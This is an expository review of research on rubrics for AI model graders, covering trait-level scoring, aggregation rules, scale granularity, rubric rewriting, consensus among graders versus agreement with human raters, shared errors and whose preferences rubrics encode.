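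Splitting the score into traits, with no other change, also showed no reliable benefit in a third comparison. In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score four kinds of text, either with one overall score or trait by trait, then adjusted both sets of scores to the human scale using the same 200 human-scored examples. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.541 for overall scores and 0.496 for trait-by-trait scores on one collection of essays, and 0.561 and 0.574 on short descriptions of data. On summaries, agreement for trait-by-trait scores was close to zero, at 0.090 against 0.366 for overall scores. Trait-by-trait scoring also used about four times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for, per essay in that collection.

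Criterion scores are still useful for feedback and for checking a grader's work. A team that asks for them should test how closely the model's scores match human scores on each criterion.

The form of the rubric may also matter less than how much human raters agree about the work. On instruction following, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.792 with the human average when all three experts gave the same rating, 0.559 when two did, and 0.220 when all three differed. No edit in the study had an effect that large on overall scores. Some of the difference probably arises because experts tend to be unanimous about clear successes and failures, which are easy to rank.

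### How the aggregation rule changes a ranking

When a rubric does produce several scores, the rule for combining them can create or hide disagreement. Suppose a grader gives two essays these scores on a scale of 1 to 6:

| | Ideas | Organization | Conventions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Essay B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Averaging puts essay A ahead by one point. Under Huynh and colleagues' unweighted rule, Pareto dominance, the winner can't score worse on any criterion. Essay A scores lower on conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation), so neither essay wins. If A had received a 3 for conventions, it would have won under both rules.

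If a human rater prefers essay A overall, a model that gave exactly the scores in the table would agree with that rater under averaging. Under Pareto dominance, the pair would count as a tie and lower the model's tau. The two rules can never produce opposite winners, because an essay that wins under Pareto dominance also has the higher average. A weighted average, however, would put essay B first if conventions counted more than four times as much as each of the other criteria.

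Something close to this probably happened with the persuasive essays. The raters who gave overall scores were told to ignore errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar, but conventions was one of the five separate criteria. An essay could therefore fail to win because of a quality that the overall raters were not supposed to consider. When Huynh and colleagues combined GPT-4o's separate scores in this way, the combined scores had a tau of only 0.279 with people's overall scores, compared with 0.437 for GPT-4o's own overall scores. The edited rubric raised the tau for the combined scores to 0.401.

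The rule also makes it harder for a model's scores to produce a winner than a person's. If a person gives both essays a 3 for organization, the tie doesn't stop either from winning. A model's probability-weighted scores might be 3.02 and 2.98, and that tiny difference can block a win. Each extra criterion adds another chance of this. With five unrelated criteria and no ties, only one pair of essays in 16 would have a winner. Real essay scores are strongly correlated, so the true share is much higher. Huynh and colleagues describe the resulting agreement as a lower bound.

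Another option is to learn the weights from human scores. The RULERS grading system turns a rubric into a fixed checklist of 20 items, requires word-for-word quotations as evidence and uses human-scored examples to learn how to convert the results into a final score. With 200 such examples, its scores agreed with human scores better than a single overall score did on all four kinds of text. Kappa rose from 0.541 to 0.708 on the first collection of essays and from 0.366 to 0.398 on summaries.

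The comparison somewhat favours RULERS, because it could learn how much each trait mattered, while the simpler method had only one number to adjust. RULERS also needs enough human scores to learn from. With 50 examples instead of 200, it did worse on summaries than the adjusted overall score, at 0.281 against 0.362. Still, the results suggest that splitting a rubric can bring model scores closer to human scores if someone finds out how people weigh the parts.

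### Two, three or five levels

A finer scale can record partial success, but it also gives graders more boundaries to disagree about. Sharma and colleagues asked for one of three verdicts on each criterion: satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. When they merged the last two, macro F1 between the annotators and the three model graders (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) rose from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76.

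That figure overstates the benefit of a two-level rubric. Nobody graded with one. The two-level scores came from the same verdicts after "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" were merged, so any disagreement between those two categories disappeared. Macro F1 also tends to be higher with fewer categories. A grader that guessed at random would get about 0.33 with three equally common categories and 0.50 with two, a gap of 17 points. People and models who had to choose between "satisfied" and "not satisfied" from the start might have marked some of the partial cases "satisfied".

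The middle level made little difference when comparing systems, though. The three research agents ranked in the same order on both scales, with Gemini's agent first at 67.7% of the available points on three levels and 61.5% on two. Whether partial credit justifies the lower agreement therefore depends on its purpose. It may matter more to a developer tracking gradual improvement than to someone choosing between two products.

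Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found a similar decline on short answers to science questions. Their grader, Qwen 2.5-72B, chose from two, three or five labels. With two labels (correct and incorrect), it matched the reference labels 76% of the time (kappa 0.51). With five, it matched them 57% of the time (kappa 0.34). The fall in kappa is better evidence than the fall in percentage agreement, because kappa corrects for chance matches, which are rarer with more labels.

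However, the five labels include "contradictory" and "irrelevant", which are different ways to be wrong rather than steps on a scale. The experiment therefore shows a drawback of more distinctions, not specifically of finer ones. Some of the errors concern degree. The most common was confusion between "correct" and "partially correct", and the model also often called irrelevant answers partially correct.

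More labels also made the model less consistent with itself. Deng and colleagues ran it ten times on each answer and kept a verdict only if enough runs agreed. At the strictest agreement threshold, the two-label scheme produced verdicts for 85.6% of answers, and 81.1% of those verdicts were right. The five-label scheme produced verdicts for only 54% of answers, and 64.1% of those were right. A team that used five labels and sent the uncertain cases to people would therefore have to mark nearly half the answers by hand, and the model's verdicts on the rest would still be less accurate than with two labels.

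### Reordering, rewording and rewriting

Changing a rubric's form without changing its meaning shouldn't affect its scores. Hong and colleagues tested this by using each rubric in its original form, in reverse order and in different words. In their example, the reversed rubric gives the same descriptions of the scores, but from 1 to 5 instead of from 5 to 1. When GPT-4o-mini simply read the rubric and gave an overall score, reversing the order sharply reduced its agreement with people, most of all on student essays. The effect of rewording varied by task.

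This result is more worrying than the earlier finding on political events because the order affected how well the model matched people. In the earlier finding, reversing a codebook changed many of the models' answers but left accuracy almost the same. RULERS had about the same agreement in either order, plausibly because it converts the rubric into a checklist once and then uses that checklist for every text. The test covered only one small model from 2024, so it can't show how newer graders would respond, but it is a reason to try a rubric in more than one order.

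Having a model rewrite a rubric seems riskier than rewording it, because the model may change what the criteria require. Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand each human-written criterion with qualifications and examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the annotators, measured by macro F1, then fell by 15 to 22 percentage points. On reports by Gemini's research agent, for instance, it fell from 0.760 to 0.564 on a two-level scale. Short examples in the criteria had helped the same grader, so examples alone can't explain the drop. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the longer text shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

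The drop may also be so large because the annotators appear to have judged by the original criteria. If the model added a condition that they had never applied, a grader that followed the expanded text faithfully would agree with them less. The experiment is therefore good evidence against giving a model-expanded rubric only to the model, but it does not show what would happen if people used the expanded text too.

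In a similar test in the RAND study, a model rewrote the whole rubric to make it clearer and more structured. The average error hardly changed on essays, going from 0.129 to 0.135, but on replies to harmful requests it rose from 0.119 to 0.454. Four of the five models had almost the same error on those replies, 0.436 or 0.437, which suggests that the new rubric led them all to give nearly every reply the same score. A quick trial on a few dozen human-scored replies would probably have revealed the problem.

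### Written rules or past decisions

A rubric could show a grader how people decided earlier cases instead of stating rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Members of the research team labelled every post under Bluesky's policy, agreeing with a kappa of 0.81. Several models judged the posts using either the full written policy of about 3,000 words or about 100 example posts, ten for each type of violation and ten safe ones.

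On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples. Only 2.7% of these posts broke the rules, so each F1 depends on about 27 violations, too few for the 0.01 difference to be meaningful. GPT-5.6 also had almost the same F1 with both approaches, at 0.41 and 0.42.

A model can get similar F1 scores with two versions of a rubric but make different errors. GPT-5.6 found 58% of the violations when given rules and 88% when given examples, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 31% to 27%. The open model Gemma 4 changed in the same direction, and its F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47. A platform might prefer to use examples and miss fewer violations if human reviewers check the flagged posts, but perhaps not if it removes posts automatically.

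The examples were at a disadvantage because they were decisions by Bluesky's own moderation service, and the research team disagreed with some of those, judging about 16% of a sample of moderated posts to be safe. So the examples sometimes reflected a different standard from the answer key. They also took longer to process. Many contained images, and Gemma 4 handled about 10 posts a minute with them, compared with 49 using the written policy. For the commercial models, examples roughly tripled the cost.

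Most models did best with typical examples, the posts closest to the average for each type of violation. They did much worse when the examples were the moderated posts most similar to the one under review, and flagged too many posts, especially as rude. A likely reason is that nearly all of these examples were violations. A harmless joke would appear beside ten similar jokes that the platform had penalized and none that it had allowed. For rubric authors, the more useful anchor examples may be two answers that look alike but deserve different scores.

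## If clearer wording makes models agree, are they closer to human judgement?

Testing a change to a rubric normally requires human scores, and expert scores are expensive. Disagreement among model graders is a cheaper signal. If several of them apply the same clause and reach different verdicts, the clause may be ambiguous. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether rewriting such clauses brings graders closer to people, or only closer to one another.

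### Rewriting the disputed clauses

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first splits the rubric for each quality, such as coherence, into separate clauses. Five model graders then mark a fifth of the material as pass, fail or not applicable on every clause. A clause's disagreement rate is the share of the ten pairs of graders that gave different verdicts. The editor rewrites the clauses with the highest rates, up to five per quality but never more than half of the quality's clauses. It is given the items the graders disagreed on and their reasons, but no human scores. If the graders were unanimous on some items, the new clause also includes one or two pairs of examples, each with a pass and a fail.

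The graders were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Several are late-2026 models, so the results can't be due to outdated graders.

Han and Kim used three datasets with existing human scores: 400 news summaries from SummEval, 1,000 judgements of medical replies from HealthBench, and 360 chatbot replies from USR. They compared the edited rubric with the original and with a control version in which the editor had rewritten the same number of other clauses. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR. The table shows the differences with their 95% confidence intervals.

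| | Alpha among graders, edited minus original | Agreement with people, edited minus original | Alpha among graders, edited minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

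On SummEval, the graders clearly agreed more with one another, but their agreement with the experts barely changed. Tau fell by 0.007, which, ignoring ties, means the graders put three or four more pairs of summaries per 1,000 in the wrong order.

Han and Kim calculated the intervals by drawing articles or conversations at random, with repeats, 10,000 times, recalculating the difference each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. For SummEval, the interval runs from a loss of 0.037 in tau to a gain of 0.021, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect on agreement with experts, but a gain as large as the one in alpha looks unlikely. Even that is a little uncertain, because the evaluation summaries came from only 20 articles.

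The decline in agreement with people on HealthBench isn't statistically significant after correcting for the table's nine comparisons. Its interval excludes zero, but if none of the effects were real and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the nine intervals would still exclude zero about 37% of the time. The edits also covered only five of the 34 HealthBench criteria, which apply to 15% of the items. Agreement on those items would have had to fall by roughly 0.15 to lower the total by 0.023, so some of the decline is probably noise.

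The evidence on whether greater consensus brings model graders closer to human judgement comes only from SummEval, because consensus didn't clearly rise on HealthBench or USR.

### Why the control matters

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.090 compared with a rubric that was only split into clauses, while rewriting other clauses as a control raised it by 0.016. The control used the same editor, the same instructions and the same number of clauses (23). It was needed because adding examples and context to a rubric can raise agreement by itself, as Huynh and colleagues found for GPT-4o on essays, so any rewriting by a capable model might have had the same effect. The larger gain from rewriting the disputed clauses suggests that disagreement among graders helps locate the clauses that they read differently.

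On all three collections, graders agreed slightly less with people when the editor had rewritten the disputed clauses than when it had rewritten the control clauses. The differences were 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR. All three intervals include zero, though the SummEval interval barely does. Example pairs were attached to 16 of the 23 control clauses, compared with 12 of the disputed ones, which may have given the control clauses an advantage.

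Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, measures and tests before the evaluation, but they recorded them in their own version-controlled files rather than in an external registry, so readers have to trust their record of what changed and when. That record lists several changes before the evaluation, including switching to a different Google model and loosening a screening test after one grader had failed it. The main result offers some reassurance because it is unfavourable to the procedure they designed.

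### How graders can settle on the wrong reading

Suppose five model graders use the electronics shop's rubric to judge whether a reply "is courteous", and they split over replies that are correct but curt. Three fail them, as the human raters did, and two pass them, so the graders match the human raters on these replies 60% of the time on average. An editor then rewrites the clause so that all five graders read it the same way. If the new text requires a friendly tone, every grader matches the human raters. If it only prohibits rude words, none does. The graders all agree in both cases, and an editor that has seen no human scores can't tell which reading the raters used.

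Han and Kim explain their result in much the same way. They suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, and using a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what each clause should mean.

In the SummEval experiment, as in Huynh and colleagues', only the models used the edited rubric. The human scores came from raters who had used the original guidelines. Agreement might have risen if people had used the new text too, as it mostly did with Nakamura and colleagues' clarified codebook. The SummEval result therefore applies to a team that clarifies the model's rubric but keeps its existing human scores.

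Another possible reason is that the comparison with people uses the five graders' average score. Averaging helps most when graders make different mistakes, because those mistakes partly cancel out. If an edit makes each grader slightly more accurate but also makes their mistakes more alike, the average may not improve.

On SummEval, average kappa rose from 0.707 to 0.757 among the three Claude graders, and rose further, from 0.578 to 0.654, among the three small models from different companies (one of them Claude Haiku 4.5). The editor was also a Claude model and might have written text that suits Claude, but these figures don't support that as a full explanation for the rise in agreement.

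Two graders can also share a plain mistake. Under one HealthBench criterion, a reply fails if it asks the user for more information. In an invented test case, a user asked where to collect a document and said which desk the clinic's directory named. The bad reply asked which desk the directory named. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that this reply broke the rule, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the reply. A statistic comparing only these two graders would have counted the case as a success.

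### Evidence of shared errors

Agreement among many model graders would be strong evidence that they were right if their errors were independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested for this independence with Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took its 84 most confident errors from seven collections of human-rated texts. Three inexpensive language models from 2026 repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Higher-priced models from the same companies repeated it in 94.8% of theirs.

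But some of these "errors" may be defensible. Of the 72 errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that, in all seven collections, graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Noisy labels alone could produce that pattern, because they lower graders' agreement with the labels but not with one another.

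Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, largely avoids the problem of noisy labels by using items that 100 people had labelled. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families took part, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

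effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. For these models, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With uncorrelated errors it would give nine, and with identical errors, one. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them, while independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

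*SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, estimates that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Its panel still beat every individual grader. Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on one dataset and did worse than its best member on two others. Neither study used a detailed rubric, so the exact numbers may not apply to rubric grading.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, by Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), tests rubrics. Five models and three people scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the models agreed with one another as well as people did (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but the correlation between models and people was only 0.207. The gap was similar for hallucinations (invented content) and much smaller for task quality, which has requirements that a grader can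 check.

The paper also estimates the effect of adding more models to the panel. It reports the results as angles, which the table converts to approximate correlations with the average score of two people.

| Rubric | One model | Five models, averaged | Unlimited models (estimate) | A third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
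| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that adding models moves the average towards a view the models share rather than the human one. The table supports a milder version of this conclusion. Averaging five models helps a lot, and further models add little. On the first two rubrics, even an unlimited panel falls slightly short of a single person, but for hallucinations the shortfall is only about 0.01. The five models date from 2025 or earlier. The paper also classes hallucinations as a subjective rubric, which is debatable. A grader that lacks the local facts can't tell what an answer has invented, so missing knowledge may explain part of that shortfall.

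Graders with the same gap in their knowledge may all judge an answer by how polished it looks. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes an investment pitch for a Chinese company that sells after-school tutoring. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 and praised its tone and formatting. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the graders had to recall relevant knowledge before writing a rubric and scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5, but Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

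Across many tasks, this method reduced the average correlation between graders from 0.643 to 0.426 for one model's writing and from 0.667 to 0.529 for another's. Song and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the earlier consensus was largely superficial. But the new method also had each grader write its own rubric, and graders who look for different things will disagree more. In a follow-up test, giving the graders the same five headings, such as "Style" and "Structure", more than doubled their agreement, even though each still wrote its own criteria. Song and colleagues had no human scores, so they can't say which method was more accurate. The tutoring example shows that consensus can be superficial, but the averages don't show how often it is.

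A single grader can be consistently wrong too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, nearly the maximum, but its position bias was 0.192, which means it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time instead of half the time. Not all model graders show this much bias, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was only 0.004. Han and Kim found that after the edits to the SummEval rubric, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed more with the other graders on average, even though they changed their own scores more often between runs.

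### Dropping disputed criteria instead

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use disagreement in a different way and get a better result. They start with a large pool of criteria and discard those on which model graders disagree. Each criterion gets a score of

(answers on which all graders agree + 1) / (all answers + 2).

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and there are ten answers. If the graders are unanimous on nine of them, the criterion scores 10/12, or 0.83, and the method keeps it. If they are unanimous on only eight, it scores 0.75 and the method drops it. The method needs at least three graders and, like Han and Kim's, uses no human labels to choose criteria.

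On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with labels from practising attorneys, the filter raised kappa between the graders' majority verdicts and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. A looser threshold of 0.50 gave 0.661. Agreement also rose on financial reports, but the reference labels there came from a model, so that result is not evidence about human judgement.

Dropping a clause can succeed where rewriting it fails because dropping it requires less information. A team only needs to know that the clause is a problem, which disagreement can show. To rewrite it correctly, the team also has to know what people take it to mean.

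When models agree without any rewording of the rubric, their shared verdict is also more likely to be right. In Kohli's main test, the majority verdict was right on 91% of the items where all nine models agreed, but on only about 63% of the rest. Keeping only the items where models agree will therefore usually keep the more accurate verdicts. Rewriting a clause until graders agree may not remove whatever made the item hard, so the resulting agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement on the original wording.

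But part of the gain from dropping criteria comes from setting an easier test. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and graders match people 90% of the time on six of them and 60% of the time on the other four. Overall agreement is 78%. Dropping the four hard criteria raises it to 90% without changing any verdicts. The rubric also covers less, and if the four dropped criteria were about safety, the higher agreement might not justify losing them. Chen and colleagues likewise used the same verdicts before and after filtering. In one group of financial tasks, their strictest filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria. They don't report how many survived on JudgmentBench.

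The evidence from JudgmentBench has other weaknesses. A criterion's score barely predicted how well graders matched people on it (a correlation of 0.127), so the filter was a poor guide to individual criteria. The graders passed between 55.6% and 62.9% of the items, while people passed 47.1%, and filtering did not fully remove this leniency. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that shared errors can inflate consensus, so the filter could keep a criterion that every grader misreads in the same way.

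The two studies used different tasks, graders and measures, so they don't establish that dropping criteria is better than rewriting them. A fair test would apply both methods to the same rubric and compare the resulting scores for whole answers with experts' overall ratings. Dropping a criterion that matters to experts would then tend to make the scores match their ratings less closely.

Closer agreement with the attorneys' labels may not mean better judgements of legal work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write answers at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys' rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.150 when they used the rubrics.

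## Whose preferences does a rubric carry?

Two people writing rubrics for the same task will rarely produce the same one. For the electronics shop, one author might give courtesy half the points and another might leave it out. Authors' preferences enter a rubric through the criteria, weights and examples they choose and how they interpret words such as "courteous". Graders who follow the rubric then apply those preferences to every answer, so high agreement between graders can't reveal the problem.

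### Patterns copied from examples

Some of the best measurements come from a related task, in which people wrote test questions instead of scoring answers. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that test how well models understand language. To build each dataset, researchers gave online workers instructions with a few sample questions, and the workers wrote the rest. Parmar and colleagues found the most common word pattern in each set of samples, then counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

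On average, about 73% of the sample questions in the instructions had the dominant pattern, as did about 61% of the questions that workers wrote. In one dataset, QUOREF, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions, about 59% of which began with "What is the name", compared with about 36% of the sample questions.

Some of these patterns may just be ordinary English. In a science dataset, every sample question had "What" followed by a verb such as "is", and so did 84% of the workers' questions. But people often ask science questions that way. To check this, Parmar and colleagues took two datasets and compared questions from workers who had seen samples with those from workers who had not. The dominant pattern was much less common without the samples, which is better evidence of copying than the averages.

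The patterns also affected models that learned from the questions. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of T5, an early language model, only on questions with the dominant pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. On the six datasets where they tested both sizes, the smaller model scored an average of 8.6 points lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger one 4.4 points lower. Question difficulty may explain part of these gaps but not all, because they fell to 5.2 and about 1.5 points on the same test when training also included other questions.

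Anchor examples may affect graders in the same way, though this is an inference. If every top-scoring anchor essay opens with an anecdote, a grader may start to treat anecdotes as a sign of quality, even though no criterion mentions them. Adding examples of the same kind may not help, since several of the datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had more samples than average.

### One view or many

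*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. *Prescriptive* guidelines set out one view, which raters are supposed to apply whether or not they share it. A platform that enforces a hate speech policy needs guidelines of this kind. *Descriptive* guidelines ask raters for their own views, as a survey does, and a researcher who studies what different people find hateful needs these instead.

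To show the difference, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
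| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

With the detailed guidelines, the labels still reflected personal preference, but it was the preference of whoever wrote the guidelines instead of the 20 annotators. A different writer with a stricter definition might have got an equally high kappa. The advantage of detailed guidelines is that their writer's view is on paper, where other people can challenge it. With descriptive guidelines, it is often unclear whether annotators disagree because they hold different beliefs or because someone made a careless mistake.

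Raters given the short definition were told to apply a standard, but they agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal feelings. The posts that divided raters within each group did not differ systematically between the two groups either. A rubric that names a quality and defines it in a sentence may therefore look prescriptive while leaving raters to follow their own habits.

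In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which OpenAI collected training data by having annotators rank replies to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some annotators favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues attribute such choices to underspecified instructions, which leave annotators to rely on personal biases.

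The researchers replaced the general instructions with short yes/no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a brief apology or criticizes the user's values. Rules specify which combinations of these are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. A model grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula turns the probabilities into a reward used to train the model. The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, while a model trained on human safety rankings scored 91.7.

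This is weaker evidence about vague instructions than it first appears. The hotline story is reported without a count, and the two training methods differed in much more than how detailed their instructions were. A model trained only to be helpful, with no safety rankings, scored 95.8, so the rules improved on that by only 1.3 points.

The rules also reflect their writers' preferences. Someone at OpenAI decided that a refusal should include a short apology and that a reply about self-harm should acknowledge the user's emotional state. The researchers themselves labelled the 518 replies used to adjust the grader's prompts. They assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on the policy, and they leave how to write a good one outside the paper's scope. Detailed rules reduced the annotators' discretion and gave the policy's writers more influence.

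### Criteria that change during grading

Prescriptive guidelines work only if their writers know what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often work this out as they grade. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a model's outputs, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and then looks for automatic checks that match those marks. Nine professionals who work with language models tried it on a task that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

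Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most entities. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before judging some outputs.

The proper-noun rule moved closer to what the model was already doing. A rubric written after reading one model's outputs may therefore be lenient about that model's habits, which could make it unfair for comparing that model with another. The study doesn't test this, but it would be a reason to read outputs from several models before finalizing the criteria.

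Even people who agree on the wording of a criterion may want different things from it. All the participants in the EvalGen study had a rule against entities with hashtags. One wanted the output to leave out "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

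A model that suggests criteria may also influence people's preferences. All nine participants in the study used suggestions from GPT-4 at some point, and eight were pleasantly surprised by how well these reflected what they wanted. GPT-4 may have predicted their preferences correctly, or it may have shaped them, since people who see a plausible list are less likely to think of something missing from it. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody wrote a full set of criteria unaided.

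### Half the points for expression

The effect of weights is easiest to see in a study that reports every criterion separately. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores of 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored the essays with a 16-criterion rubric that gives 40 of its 100 points to content, 10 to organization and 50 to expression. They adapted the rubric from an official Korean framework that gives expression only 10 of 45 points.

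The models scored 18.35 points higher on average. The table shows four of the criteria that contributed most to the gap or reduced it.

| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
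| All 16 criteria | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |

Spelling and register have 15% of the points but account for 44.7% of the gap. A criterion's influence on a comparison depends on both its weight and how much the scores differ, and here they differed a great deal. An essay gets all 10 points for spelling if errors make up less than 1% of its words, and none if they make up 3% or more, so a student who makes nine mistakes in 300 words gets zero. The models got full marks in all 72 of their ratings, so the criterion distinguished them sharply from the students but not from one another.

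The rubric also applied this standard to children of every age. The gap was 24.75 points for elementary-school essays and 8.63 for high-school essays, though these figures are rough because there were only two student essays at each level. An author who wanted to measure how well children write for their age would have set different thresholds.

Other weights would have changed the size of the gap but probably not its direction. Park and Han recalculated the totals with equal weight for every criterion, and again with equal weight for content, organization and expression. The students came last both times. Without spelling and register, the models would still lead by about 10 points out of 85. Creative content would have to count about seven times as much for the students to match the models. Rankings are less secure where scores are close. Llama 3.1 beat another model, Solar, under the original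 weights, but Solar was narrowly ahead when the three dimensions counted equally.

Natural phrasing is a different problem because the readers did not share a standard. The rubric lists only two scores for it, 5 for "appropriate" and 0 for "inappropriate". One reader gave every model a higher average than the students. Another gave the students an average of 4.17 and no model more than 0.83. The third rated GPT-4o level with the students and the other models lower. The single-reader intraclass correlation was 0.09 for this criterion and 0.61 for the total score. The students' higher average on natural phrasing therefore doesn't reflect a preference that all three readers shared.

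The readers' ideas about machine writing could have affected both the rubric's criteria and the scores. They helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set had come from models, and it includes two creativity criteria, worth 20 points, that the official framework lacks. While scoring, they also recorded a guess about who had written each essay. No model graded the essays, so the study is evidence only about rubrics and human readers.

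### Contested words and "ambiguity collapse"

The three Korean readers visibly disagreed about "natural". A single model grader would have produced one set of scores, with no sign that the word was in dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the phrase "ambiguity collapse" for cases like this, where a term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one without the discussion people would normally have.

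They recognize that people and institutions also settle on one meaning all the time, but argue that models differ in three ways. First, models are cheap to use and always available, so one tendency can affect a great many decisions. Second, people often treat a model's output as the final answer, whereas they feel free to reply to a colleague's opinion. Third, a decision by a court or medical body has named authors, stated reasons and a way to appeal, which a model's verdict usually lacks.

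One of their case studies examines OpenAI's proposed method for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, in which a model grader applies a detailed rubric to look for faults such as one-sided coverage or dismissing the user's viewpoint. The rubric uses terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. The grader has to choose one interpretation to give a score, but the score then looks as if it followed directly from the rubric.

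Better definitions would solve part of the problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but its boundary is not. "Harmful" could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a rubric can specify which. But even with a clear definition of emotional harm, graders will sometimes be unsure whether a post is harmful enough to remove, and will have to make a value judgement.

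The paper concedes that models often have to select a single interpretation to be useful, and considers this a concern only when it causes a specific harm, such as hiding reasonable alternatives from the user. A benchmark needs a score and a moderation system needs a decision, so a rubric for either must favour some reading, and it matters more who chooses it. If the rubric's author chooses a reading and publishes it, the result is much like the prescriptive guidelines that Röttger and colleagues describe, and people can object to it. If the author leaves the word open to interpretation, the model selects a reading instead, and nobody may notice.

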